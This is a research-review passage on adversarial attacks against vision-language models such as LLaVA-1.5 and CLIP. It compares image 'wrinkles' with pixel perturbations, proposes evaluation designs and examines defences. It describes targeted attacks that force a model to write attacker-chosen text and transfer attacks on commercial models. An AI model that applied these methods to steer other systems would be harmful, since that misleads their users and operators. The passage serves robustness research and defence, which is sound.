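Norm-bounded perturbations remove almost all of the model's performance even at 2/255. They also let an attacker choose what the model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues picked six texts, such as "Sell your stocks", and tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce each of them from 25 photographs. At 2/255 they succeeded all 150 times. This took 10,000 steps per image, and attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often. Comparable control has not been shown with wrinkles, because the wrinkle search is designed only to make a CLIP model mislabel an image.

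These models are old, but researchers still use them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retested LLaVA-1.5 and showed how much the result depends on the strength of the attack. A single run of Auto-PGD against one reference answer lowered its VQAv2 score from 75.5 to 28.4 at 4/255. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered the score only to 26.3, but a stronger, multi-stage attack at that budget, like the one Schlarmann and colleagues used, lowered it to 0.

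In the single run, LLaVA-1.5 scored 6.2 on TextVQA at 4/255 and 6.5 at 8/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so a complete search at 8/255 would have found a score of 6.2 or lower. The single run therefore missed more damaging images. A score under attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case score, and this applies to the wrinkle scores too.

### Attacks on the image encoder alone

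The wrinkle search targeted a CLIP model, not the written answers. In the closest norm-bounded design, *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) ran PGD against the image encoder alone. It used 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, then 40 steps with a budget of 51/255, at which the noise is obvious.

To score captions, they asked the model for a short description of each image, compared it with every reference caption in the collection, and counted a success if the closest match belonged to the right image. Many captions resemble each other, so scores are low even for unchanged images.

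| Model | VQAv2, unchanged | VQAv2, 8/255 | VQAv2, 51/255 | Captions, unchanged | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 66.9 | 50.6 | 42.4 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.1 | 56.3 | 42.8 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Under a norm-bounded attack at 8/255, LLaVA-1.5 lost 14 points on questions and InstructBLIP lost 20. With wrinkles, they lost 23 and 27. Taken at face value, these results show that wrinkles harmed answers more than an attack with twice the usual budget and full access to the encoder's gradients.

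On labels, by contrast, PGD lowered accuracy more than wrinkles did. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on COCO objects fell from 89% to 31% with PGD and to 42% with wrinkles. EVA-CLIP's fell from 94% to 19% with PGD and to 66% with wrinkles.

Part of the explanation may be that PGD aimed at the main object damages little else. In one example from Cui and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gets the colour of a plane wrong in an attacked picture but still correctly answers whether the photograph was taken at sunset. A wrinkle bends and darkens the whole picture, so it can spoil answers about the background too. Cui and colleagues found the largest losses on questions that begin with "what" and much smaller ones on those that begin with "is" or "can". They take this as further evidence that the attack only affects answers about the attacked object. But "is" and "can" questions usually have a yes-or-no answer,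 so guessing could produce the same pattern.

The attack may also have been weaker than its budget suggests. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero on nearly every dataset they tried with a budget of 2/255, while Cui and colleagues only reduced it to 31% with four times that budget. Cui and colleagues ran fewer steps and describe using the plain cosine similarities as class scores, which CLIP normally multiplies by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. Without that factor, 80 class names with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3 would all get probabilities between about 1.1% and 1.4%. The attack would then raise the scores of all the wrong names almost equally, when it should concentrate on the highest-scoring one. If this happened, a better-built attack on the encoder might do more damage than wrinkles on questions too.

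Another of their results shows that an image that fools CLIP may not fool a vision-language model that uses the same encoder. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change, measured in the L2 norm, that is just enough to flip the label. At the attack's stronger setting, CLIP labelled only 0.04% of the images correctly, but LLaVA-1.5, using the same encoder, still named the object 77% of the time, compared with 88% on unchanged images. A change that moves the encoder's vector just past the border between two labels may leave most of its content intact for the language model. The wrinkle search also favours small changes, because once CLIP is wrong it selects for closeness to the original image. Wrinkles chosen for their effect on the written answer could therefore do more damage than the published ones.

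### How far the images transfer

Adversarial images transfer most easily between models that share an encoder. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when Schlarmann and colleagues gave it images they had made to attack OpenFlamingo at 4/255. Images made to attack LLaVA-1.5 lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The two models use different language models and connectors, so the shared CLIP encoder accounts for much of the drop in scores.

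A harder test withholds the target's encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made a single pattern of pixel changes, with a budget of 12/255, and added it to every image. They computed it on as many as 64 public CLIP encoders and kept the encoders of the models under test out of that collection. Each step changes the pattern so that the encoders' vectors for the altered images point away from those for the originals. To save time, a step uses only a few encoders, the ones with the highest value of

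$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

R_i is a running average of how well encoder i has resisted the pattern, n_i is the number of times the method has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices. The formula favours encoders that are hard to fool or that the method has rarely tried.

The number of encoders matters more than the rule for choosing them. In labelling tests, a pattern computed on one encoder removed 48% of accuracy on average. Drawing at random from 16 encoders raised this to 67%, and choosing them by formula raised it only to 69%. On COCO captions, going from one encoder to 64 increased the share of the score lost from 9% to 30% for LLaVA and from 19% to 64% for BLIP-2.

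Commercial models are harder to judge. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang used LLaVA to make adversarial images, then tested them on Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Ordinary PGD succeeded 0.6% to 2.4% of the time, while their own attack, which also alters the text prompt, succeeded 38% to 50% of the time. These figures call for caution because, in most of the paper's main comparisons, the new method beats the same rival by exactly 0.05 on all four tasks, a pattern that separate measurements would rarely produce. Their attack also tries to make the model produce a text chosen in advance. If only that text counts as success, an attack counted as a failure may still have caused a wrong answer.

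The low PGD figures fit what Huang and colleagues found with a single encoder. An adversarial image optimized against one model often depends on details that other models don't share, and attackers address this by optimizing the image against many models at once.

The published wrinkle results cover only the easier case of a shared encoder, so they don't show whether wrinkles or pixel changes transfer better to unfamiliar encoders. Hu and colleagues could test this without a new search by giving each of their four sets of wrinkled images to all six models that write text.

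### Why the figures do not give a ranking

Huang and colleagues express damage as the share of the clean score that an attack removes:

$$\frac{s_{clean}-s_{adv}}{s_{clean}}.$$

The same formula puts the other results in comparable form. The table uses LLaVA because most of the studies tested a version of it.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Caption score lost | Question score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
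| Random wrinkles | no optimisation, as far as the label shows | 28% | 19% |
| Searched wrinkles | scores from the same encoder | 31% | 34% |
| Huang and colleagues, 12/255 | gradients of other encoders | 30% | 32% |
| Cui and colleagues, 8/255 | gradients of the same encoder | 64% | 18% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, 4/255, images made for OpenFlamingo | gradients of a model with the same encoder | 78% | not reported |
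| Malik and colleagues, 4/255, single run | gradients of the whole model | 89% | 62% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, 4/255 | gradients of the whole model | 97% | 100% |

Differences in the attackers' access to the model explain much of the spread in results. Attacks that followed gradients from the model's answer reduced scores to nearly zero, while attacks that worked through an encoder reduced question-answering scores much less. The wrinkle search used only CLIP's label scores, and nobody knows what it would have found with more access.

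The caption figures also come from different measures. CIDEr falls almost to zero when a caption describes the wrong scene, but GPT-4's rating can stay well above zero. In the AdvDreamer tests of GPT-4o's captions, measures of shared wording fell about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as GPT-4's rating did. If the same ratio held for wrinkles, their 31% loss on GPT-4's rating would be about 42% to 51% on a wording measure. This is only a rough estimate, but wrinkles and the pattern from *X-Transfer Attacks* may not harm captions equally, even though their losses look equal in the table.

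The images and questions also differ. Hu and colleagues used 300 photographs that each show one object clearly. Schlarmann and colleagues drew 500 at random from each dataset. Huang and colleagues' question-answering scores come from OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge.

Even with all of this matched, wrinkles and pixel budgets would have no common scale of size. Everything allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a larger pixel budget gives a stronger attack in a clear sense. Wrinkles don't fit into this ordering, because shading alone takes a wrinkled image far outside 4/255, and a few overlapping ripples could not produce the fine pattern that PGD computes.

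Even allowing for these differences, an attacker with the whole model's gradients does far more damage to these older models within a 4/255 bound than the published wrinkles do. LLaVA-1.5 answered no questions correctly under the strongest attacks and 45% correctly under wrinkles, a gap too large for differences in scoring or photographs to explain. For attackers without those gradients, the evidence doesn't show which kind of change is worse.

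### Which change an ordinary user might meet

A damaging norm-bounded perturbation almost never arises by accident. Under the simple assumption of equal gradients, a standard inequality for sums of random signs (Hoeffding's) gives the probability that random changes of ±ε achieve even 1% of the full effect on the loss:

$$P \le \exp\left(-\frac{0.01^2\,n}{2}\right) = \exp(-16.9),$$

which is less than one in 20 million. The experiments agree. Malik and colleagues found that random noise barely changed LLaVA's scores on ordinary photographs. On attacked photographs, the same kind of noise undid much of the damage, so the attack depends on an exact pattern that chance is very unlikely to produce. Ordinary users would meet such images only if someone made them and put them where the model would read them, for example on a web page.

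Random wrinkles, by contrast, lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on questions by 13 points. The expected loss in everyday use also depends on how often such wrinkles occur. If one photograph in 50 had a wrinkle like the simulated ones, overall accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a point (13/50). For a company that processes many creased receipts, the share might be one in two, and the loss would then be over six points. Both estimates assume that real creases are as harmful as the simulated ones and that a single random wrinkle produced the 13-point drop, and neither assumption is certain.

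Wrinkles are therefore a more relevant test for accidental failures than norm-bounded perturbations. The size of the problem is unknown because the wrinkle study does not include the measurements of real photographs needed to estimate it.

### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would use the same photographs and questions, the same source encoder and the same limit on effort for both kinds of perturbation. The 300 COCO photographs and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 are a convenient starting point because wrinkle results for them already exist. The target models should include one with the same encoder (LLaVA-1.5), one with a different encoder (BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP) and at least one recent model.

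The attacks should run under two kinds of access:

- **Scores only.** Each attack gets 350 evaluations per photograph. The wrinkle search can stay a genetic algorithm. For pixel changes, Square Attack is suitable, since it alters random squares within the budget and keeps each alteration that raises the loss.
- **Gradients.** PGD attacks the pixels, and the same gradients, carried back through the resampling step, adjust the wrinkle settings. A gradient step costs about three times as much computing as an evaluation, so 350 evaluations pay for about 117 steps. Gradient attacks on rotations tend to get stuck, so the wrinkle attack should restart from several random surfaces within that limit.

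All the attacks should maximise the same loss and continue after the model first gives a wrong label. Otherwise, one method might stop just past the boundary between two labels while another increases the loss further. The strength setting, rather than a similarity term in the search, should limit how much the image changes.

Wrinkles and pixel changes have no common measure of size, but human accuracy can serve as one. The tester applies each kind of change at several strengths, for example pixel budgets from 2/255 to 64/255 and wrinkles at a quarter, half, full and double strength. People then answer the same questions as the models. Plotting each model's accuracy against people's accuracy gives one curve for wrinkles and one for pixel changes. If people answer 90% of questions correctly both at half-strength wrinkles and at a pixel budget of 64/255, the tester compares the model's accuracy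 at those two strengths.

This standard would probably favour pixel attacks more than the published budgets do. People can usually recognise a scene through clearly visible noise, so the matching budget could be far above 8/255. A stricter standard, under which people must not notice any change, would still allow the smallest budgets but rule out most of the published wrinkles, because GPT-4o rated them clearly less natural than the originals. The tester should report results under both standards, because the choice could decide which attack looks stronger.

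Each kind of change also needs random controls, made without a search. The pixel control should move every value up or down at random by the full budget, and the wrinkle control should use random settings and centres. The tester should report both the average over single random draws and the worst of 350 draws for each photograph.

For captions, the same judge should rate every version, and the tester should also compute CIDEr. The test needs more than 300 questions. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly under only one of the two attacks, and its true accuracy differs by five points between them, a paired test would need a little over 600 questions to detect the difference 80% of the time.

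## Checking whether attention shift explains the failures

*When Surfaces Lie*, by Hu and colleagues, measures the damage from wrinkles and proposes a cause, which its subtitle calls "Wrinkle-Induced Attention Shift". The proposal is that wrinkles move a model's attention from the object to other parts of the picture. Attention is a specific calculation inside the encoder, but researchers also use the word for several kinds of heat map, which can differ for the same failure.

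### How attention combines patches

An image encoder passes its patch vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector by mixing in information from the others. The layer computes three new vectors from each old one: a query q, a key k and a value v. How much vector i takes from vector j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j.$$

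Here d is the number of entries in a query. The weights w_ij are positive and sum to 1, so the output o_i is a weighted average of the values. OpenAI's CLIP transformers also have a summary vector that belongs to no patch. It gathers information from all the patches, and its final version represents the image when CLIP compares the image with captions.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a bird, a branch and the sky, and the summary vector's query gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. For simplicity, this example ignores the summary vector's attention to itself. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each patch's value has two entries, one for evidence of a bird and one for evidence of a branch. The values are (1, 0) for the bird patch, (0, 1) for the branch patch and (0, 0) for the sky patch. The output is (0.67, 0.24), which favours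 "bird".

A wrinkle could change this result in two ways. It could alter the bird patch's key, lowering its score from 2 to 0.5. The weights become 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19, and the output (0.31, 0.51) favours "branch". Or it could leave the scores, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged but reduce the bird patch's value to (0.3, 0). The output is then (0.20, 0.24), which also favours "branch".

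A real encoder does this on a much larger scale. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, each with 16 heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Each head covers 576 patches and the summary vector, so one photograph produces 384 tables of 577 by 577 weights, or about 128 million numbers. Any single heat map leaves out nearly all of them.

### Three maps of the same calculation

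A raw attention map shows the attention weights, usually those of the summary vector in the last layer, averaged over the heads. It doesn't account for what the patches contain or which label the model chose.

Grad-CAM, a method first developed for older image networks, instead works on the vectors that represent the patches' content. It computes how strongly each vector entry affects the score of a chosen label and averages this over all the patches. It then multiplies each patch's entries by these averages and adds up the products for each patch.

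Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combine weights and gradients. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a test of 22 vision-language models on misleading images, describe the calculation. For each layer, it multiplies the attention table A by the gradient of the label's score, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A = \text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A \circ A)^+\right].$$

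A relevance table R starts with each patch relevant only to itself, and each layer then adds to it by the rule R ← R + ĀR.

The table shows what each method gives the bird patch in the three-patch example, when the chosen label is "bird".

| Case | Output (bird, branch) | Raw attention | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.67, 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
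| Attention moved | 0.31, 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Content weakened | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Raw attention maps change only when the attention weights shift between patches. Grad-CAM changes only when a patch's content weakens, because it averages the effect over all patches, and the weights on three patches sum to 1 and so always average 1/3. Gradient-weighted relevance drops in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. These differences are less clear in models with many layers, but interpreting a change in a map still requires knowing which method produced it.

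A relevance map also depends on the label it is drawn for. In the clean picture, all the relevance falls on the bird patch for "bird" and on the branch patch for "branch", even though the attention weights are the same. If a researcher draws each map for the model's predicted label, the map will move whenever the prediction changes. The two maps being compared should therefore both use the correct label. They should also share one colour scale, because software often rescales each map to its own maximum, which would hide the drop from 0.33 to 0.10.

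### From the encoder to the caption

According to the attention-shift argument, captions fail because wrinkles move attention off the object, so the encoder's output omits the object and the language model describes something plausible instead.

A wrong attention weighting in CLIP doesn't necessarily affect the caption. LLaVA-1.5 discards CLIP's summary vector and gives its connector the 576 patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. A map of the summary vector's attention may therefore explain why CLIP chose the wrong label without showing what LLaVA received. The error can still affect the caption because the patches attend to one another. If the bird patch takes too much from the branch patch, its vector becomes more like a branch's, and the connector passes that information to the language model. The language model then applies its own attention to the patch vectors as it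 writes each word, so it may identify the bird from other patches or miss it even when the encoder preserved it.

In Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner test, LLaVA-1.5 still named most of the objects that CLIP mislabelled, so a wrong CLIP label is poor evidence that the encoder has lost the information needed to identify the object.

The evidence that the language model fills gaps is just as weak. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the caption for the clean picture describes a man carrying a sign, and the caption for the wrinkled version mentions a guitar. The model may have misread something it detected. In another example, the model is asked what a dog is lying on and responds that the object isn't a dog. A language model that relied on the question to fill a gap would more likely have accepted that the object was a dog and guessed a carpet or a bed.

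A tester could check whether the language model is filling gaps by asking the same questions without an image. If it is, its wrong answers about wrinkled images should match its no-image answers more often than its wrong answers about clean images do. For captions, the tester could replace the object's patch vectors with average ones and see whether the same invented objects appear.

### Measuring a shift

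Hu and colleagues' evidence that attention shifts is a set of selected heat maps for several CLIP models. The maps show high values on the object in the clean photographs and on textures or surroundings in the wrinkled ones. This fits the claim, but the paper gives no average over the 300 photographs, so readers can't tell how typical these maps are. The paper also doesn't name the method that drew the maps or the label it used, and the search wasn't designed to shift attention.

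A number for every photograph would be better evidence, and COCO supplies what it requires, because people have traced the outlines of its objects. Let a_j be the map's value for patch j and m_j the share of that patch inside the outline. The share of attention on the object is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j a_j m_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The tester computes S for the clean and the wrinkled version and subtracts. But wrinkles move the object, so the outline must move with it. If M is the original outline, equal to 1 inside the object and 0 outside, the new outline is

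$$M'(u,v) = M(u+r_u,\; v+r_v),$$

with the same displacements r_u and r_v that bent the picture.

An invented example shows the error that comes from not warping the object's outline to match the changed image. A photograph is 24 patches wide, and the object fills columns 10 to 13. Each of these columns receives 15% of the attention, 60% in total, and the other 20 columns receive 2% each. A wrinkle then moves the object two columns to the right, to columns 12 to 15, and the attention follows it exactly. With the old outline, the tester adds 2% + 2% + 15% + 15% and gets 34%. The object seems to have lost 26 percentage points of attention, but the warped outline gives the correct total, which is still 60%.

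How much the correction matters for the published wrinkles depends on the unit of displacement, which Hu and colleagues do not state. A move of two columns is 28 pixels in a 336-pixel image, well within the range of displacements their formula could mean. If the true displacement is a third of a pixel, the correction makes almost no difference.

Wrinkles can also shrink an object, and a smaller object would receive less attention even if the attention map were uniform. Dividing S by the object's share of the image area corrects for this. A result of 1 means that the object gets as much attention as it would from a uniform map.

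A lower average S would not show that the attention shift is linked to the errors. The tester should compare wrinkled photographs that CLIP mislabels with equally wrinkled ones that it labels correctly. If S falls by 20 points in both groups, wrinkling shifts attention, but the shift doesn't distinguish failures from successes. If S falls by 25 points in the failures and 5 in the successes, the shift predicts errors. The shift could still be a side effect of the wrinkling rather than the cause of the errors, because damage to the object's patches would change both their content and their keys.

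### What masking heads adds

Jia and colleagues switched off parts of the encoder instead of relying only on pictures. They used four kinds of images. The first two were photographs with misleading words physically attached to objects (the RTA-100 collection) and ImageNet photographs with wrong labels written over them. The third was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that people usually recognise but that an older classifier got wrong. The fourth, which they call language-induced, was animal pictures made by an image generator from prompts that a genetic algorithm had chosen to cause errors.

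On images with misleading text, the maps moved consistently from the object to the words, most strongly in CLIP. On ImageNet-A, the maps for CLIP and BLIP-2 were diffuse. On the animal pictures, they moved towards unimportant regions. SigLIP2, a newer encoder from Google, kept its map on the object more often and also made fewer errors. However, a gradient-based map partly reflects what the model recognised, so a model that recognises a bird will tend to have a map centred on the bird. This makes the link between maps and errors weaker evidence that attention shift explains the failures.

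It is also unclear which method produced these maps. Jia and colleagues describe Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method but label the pictures "GradCAM". They give the gradient with respect to the image, but the method they describe needs the gradient with respect to the attention weights.

For the masking test, they removed one head at a time from CLIP and measured accuracy again. A layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vectors it received,

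$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h O_l^h a_l^h,$$

where a is a head's output and O the matrix that converts it for the next layer. Masking a head deletes its term from the sum. On images with misleading text, some heads responded strongly to the writing, and masking certain single heads changed accuracy by more than 15%. For ImageNet-A and the animal pictures, Jia and colleagues found no consistent pattern of heads. They conclude that these failures are more diffuse, which limits what removing or reweighting a few heads could achieve.

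The caption that gives the 15% leaves out whether accuracy rose or fell. If masking a head raises accuracy on a cat with "dog" written on it, the head was probably carrying the misleading word, but if accuracy falls, the head was carrying something useful. It is also unclear whether the 15% is an absolute or a relative change. With 1,000 images, a change of 15 percentage points would be more than six standard errors, far too large to be the biggest chance result among several hundred heads. A relative change of 15% from an accuracy of 40% would be only six points, and chance could produce a change close to that among so many heads.

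Masking also removes a head's entire contribution, including both where it attends and what information it takes from there. It can therefore show that a head matters without showing that its attention weights caused the error. Masking one head can miss a cause that several heads share, because the others may compensate.

Wrinkles probably resemble the animal pictures and ImageNet-A more than the images with misleading text, because a wrinkle usually doesn't give the encoder a competing thing to recognise, as a written word does. If so, the audit's strongest result applies least to wrinkles. This is only an analogy, however, because the audit didn't test bent images.

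Jia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the vectors' content, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into many features of which only a few are active at once. ImageNet photographs mostly activated strong features shared by many labels, while the misleading images activated more of the rare features tied to few labels. Jia and colleagues attribute the errors to this fragmentation. But part of the difference would appear even if the encoder worked perfectly, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and the animal set has only 10. A feature spread evenly over all labels would have an entropy of about 10 bits on ImageNet but only about 3.3 bits on the animal set. Clean photographs of the same ten animals would be a fairer comparison.

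### Damaged patches as a rival explanation

Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that the failures begin in the patch vectors rather than in attention. During training, an encoder learns to recognise patterns inside patches of a fixed size. Warping, glass blur and resampling rearrange the detail within each patch, so the patch vectors may no longer match what later layers learned to use. Changes in brightness and compression mostly keep edges and shapes in place, which would explain why they do less harm. As evidence, Saxena and colleagues report that spatial distortions turn right answers into wrong ones much more often than changes in colour or brightness do, but this would also happen if warping mainly disturbed attention.

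Some of their results don't fit the hypothesis well. A horizontal flip involves no interpolation and keeps every edge sharp, yet it lowered MMBench accuracy by 6.9 points. Mirrored writing and questions about left and right could account for part of that drop. Mild shot noise changes the content of every patch but did little harm. The hypothesis therefore needs a measure of how badly a distortion disrupts a patch, such as the distance between clean and distorted patch vectors after the first layer. If that distance predicted the loss of accuracy better than ordinary pixel differences did, the evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

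Shifting a picture offers a simpler test. In an encoder with 14-pixel patches, a shift of 14 pixels moves each patch's content intact into the next position, while a shift of 7 pixels splits it between neighboring patches. With a plain margin around the scene, neither shift cuts off anything important. The shorter shift should do more harm if broken patch patterns cause the errors, and the longer shift should do more harm if only the object's position matters.

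The two accounts can both be true. In the three-patch example, the bird patch lost attention because the wrinkle altered its key, which the encoder computes from the patch's vector. Damage to a patch could therefore cause the attention shift. The accounts differ on whether the shift does further harm beyond the lost detail.

### Swapping the attention weights

Researchers had a similar dispute about attention in text classifiers. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also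 argued that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one.

After several layers of an image encoder, each patch's vector contains information from many other patches. In a photo of a bird, a high weight on a patch of sky may therefore bring in information about the bird, so the model may not have lost that information even if the attention map seems to have shifted away from the bird. A patch showing the bird can also receive a high weight when its vector no longer contains information about the bird.

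The direct way to settle the matter is to change the weights and leave the content alone, a form of what researchers call activation patching:

1. Run the encoder on the clean photograph and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it on the wrinkled photograph, but replace its weights with the saved ones. The values still come from the wrinkled image.
3. Do the reverse, with the wrinkled image's weights in the clean run.

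The result can be expressed as the share of lost accuracy that the swap restores:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{swap}-\text{Acc}_{wrinkled}}{\text{Acc}_{clean}-\text{Acc}_{wrinkled}}.$$

OpenAI's CLIP labelled 93% of clean and 42% of wrinkled photographs correctly. If using attention weights from the clean run raised accuracy on the wrinkled photographs to 80%, it would restore 38 of the 51 lost points, or 75%, and attention shift would be a major cause. If accuracy rose only to 47%, the swap would restore 10% of the loss, and most of the damage would lie in the content. As a check, the wrinkled weights can also be put into the clean run. If accuracy barely falls, the shift alone isn't enough to cause the errors.

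The object's movement is a problem here too, because saved attention weights that point to column 10 are wrong if the object is now in column 12. The tester can warp the rows and columns of each attention table along with the picture, but this is only approximate when content moves by part of a patch. It is easier to start with the version that has shading but no bending, where every patch stays in place. As a control, the tester should also insert weights from a different clean photograph. If those restore just as much accuracy, the benefit doesn't come from attending to the right object.

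Hu and colleagues report no such experiment, so attention shift remains a possible cause of the wrinkle failures and an unproven one.

### Defences that correct attention

If misplaced attention causes errors, training a model to keep it in place should prevent some of them. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, tried this against norm-bounded attacks with a method they call TGA-ZSR. They compare each patch's vector with the vector of the text and arrange the similarities in a map. While training CLIP on attacked images, they penalise the distance between two such maps:

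$$\|A_{new}(x_{adv}) - A_{orig}(x)\|_2.$$

A_new(x_adv) is the attention map that the model being trained produces for the attacked image, and A_orig(x) is the original model's map for the clean one. Another penalty keeps the trained model's maps of clean images close to the original model's.

The map used in TGA-ZSR contains similarities between patches and text, not the weights w_ij, so it tracks what the patch vectors contain. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such defences, overstates what the map shows when it describes TGA-ZSR as supervising the model's internal "reasoning process". In the three-patch example, the map would respond to the weakened bird patch and could miss the moved weights. Any success of TGA-ZSR would therefore fit the damaged-patch account at least as well as the attention account.

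In their own tests, Yu and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR performed almost the same as an earlier defence, PMG-AFT, under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. PMG-AFT keeps the model's label probabilities close to the original model's and does not use an attention map.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) retested both in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, which introduces a rival method, TRAG. They trained every model on ImageNet, used the same limit on pixel changes in training and testing, and averaged accuracy over 16 datasets. TeCoA, the simplest defence in the table, trains on attacked images without guidance from the original model.

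| Defence | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 3/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Clean, after 2/255 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.4 | 26.3 | 18.9 | 14.0 | 49.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.7 | 29.3 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.7 | 32.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 54.1 |
| TRAG | 44.4 | 35.1 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 59.6 |

Without a defence, CLIP scored 65.6% on clean images and 0.4% on images attacked at 2/255. TGA-ZSR raised the score on the attacked images to 29.3%, but TeCoA reached 26.3% without an attention map, so training on attacked images accounts for most of the recovery. TGA-ZSR scored slightly lower than TeCoA at 1/255 and almost five points higher at 4/255.

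At 2/255, much of that advantage comes from ImageNet, the training dataset, where TGA-ZSR leads TeCoA by 15.5 points. Its average lead on the other 15 datasets is 2.2 points. TRAG beats TGA-ZSR at every budget without correcting any map. It limits how far the whole-image vector can drift from the original, with the tightest limits in the directions that matter most to the text encoder. Cui, Guan and Zhang have an interest in TRAG doing well, but PMG-AFT also beats TGA-ZSR at the two smaller budgets. Correcting a map can help, but other ways of keeping a model close to the original can help as much or more.

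Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) develop the approach further in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, starting from the same observation that adversarial perturbations shift text-guided attention. Cui, Guan and Zhang's comparison includes only the 2024 version.

These results concern computed pixel changes, which don't move objects. The 2024 study offers a discouraging sign for naturally difficult images, because TGA-ZSR lowered CLIP's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-A photographs. Using the method on wrinkles would also require changing the training. The clean image's attention map would have to be warped in the same way as the image before it could serve as a target. Otherwise, the penalty would train the encoder to match the text to where the object used to be.

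## Testing whether pixel-level defences carry over

Most defences for vision-language models, including the attention-based one, produce a robust encoder by further training the image encoder on norm-bounded adversarial images. The protection would be far more useful if it carried over to creases, shadows and odd angles, but tests so far suggest that it mostly doesn't. They also suggest that fog or low contrast can hurt robust encoders much more than ordinary ones.

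### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Adversarial fine-tuning repeats two steps. Projected gradient descent first finds a pixel change within the budget that makes the loss on a training image large. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on that attacked image.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs labelled images. For an image x with correct label y, its loss is

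$$L_{TeCoA} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(z)}},$$

where f_k(z) is the cosine score of class k for the attacked image z. The loss is small if the correct class name still scores well under the most harmful change the attack could find.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. The class names all come from ImageNet, so nothing in the training keeps images in the right place relative to other words. The cosine also depends only on a vector's direction. If fine-tuning changes a photograph's vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), every cosine stays the same, and so does TeCoA's loss. But a connector trained on vectors of length 5 now receives one of length 10.

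Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels or class names. It compares the vector of the attacked image with the one that the original encoder, φ_org, gave the clean image:

$$L_{FARE} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_{org}(x)\|_2^2.$$

In the example, the loss is (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25, so FARE penalises the change in length. The unaltered image is also within the budget, so a loss of zero would mean the new encoder gives clean images the same vectors as the original encoder. Developers could then swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining anything else.

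In practice, training never brings the loss to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and a text changes by at most twice the drift divided by the length of the longer image vector. If that length is 10 and the drift is 0.5, the cosine can change by up to 0.1, which could be enough to change a label. The loss also covers only the vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 reads patch vectors from an earlier layer, so the formula alone does not guarantee good captions.

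Both methods need little computing. Schlarmann and colleagues ran ten attack steps per image and went through ImageNet twice, which took about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP.

### What the training restores

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and repeated the strong attacks that had reduced the undefended model's scores to nearly zero. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and accuracy on VQAv2.

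| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
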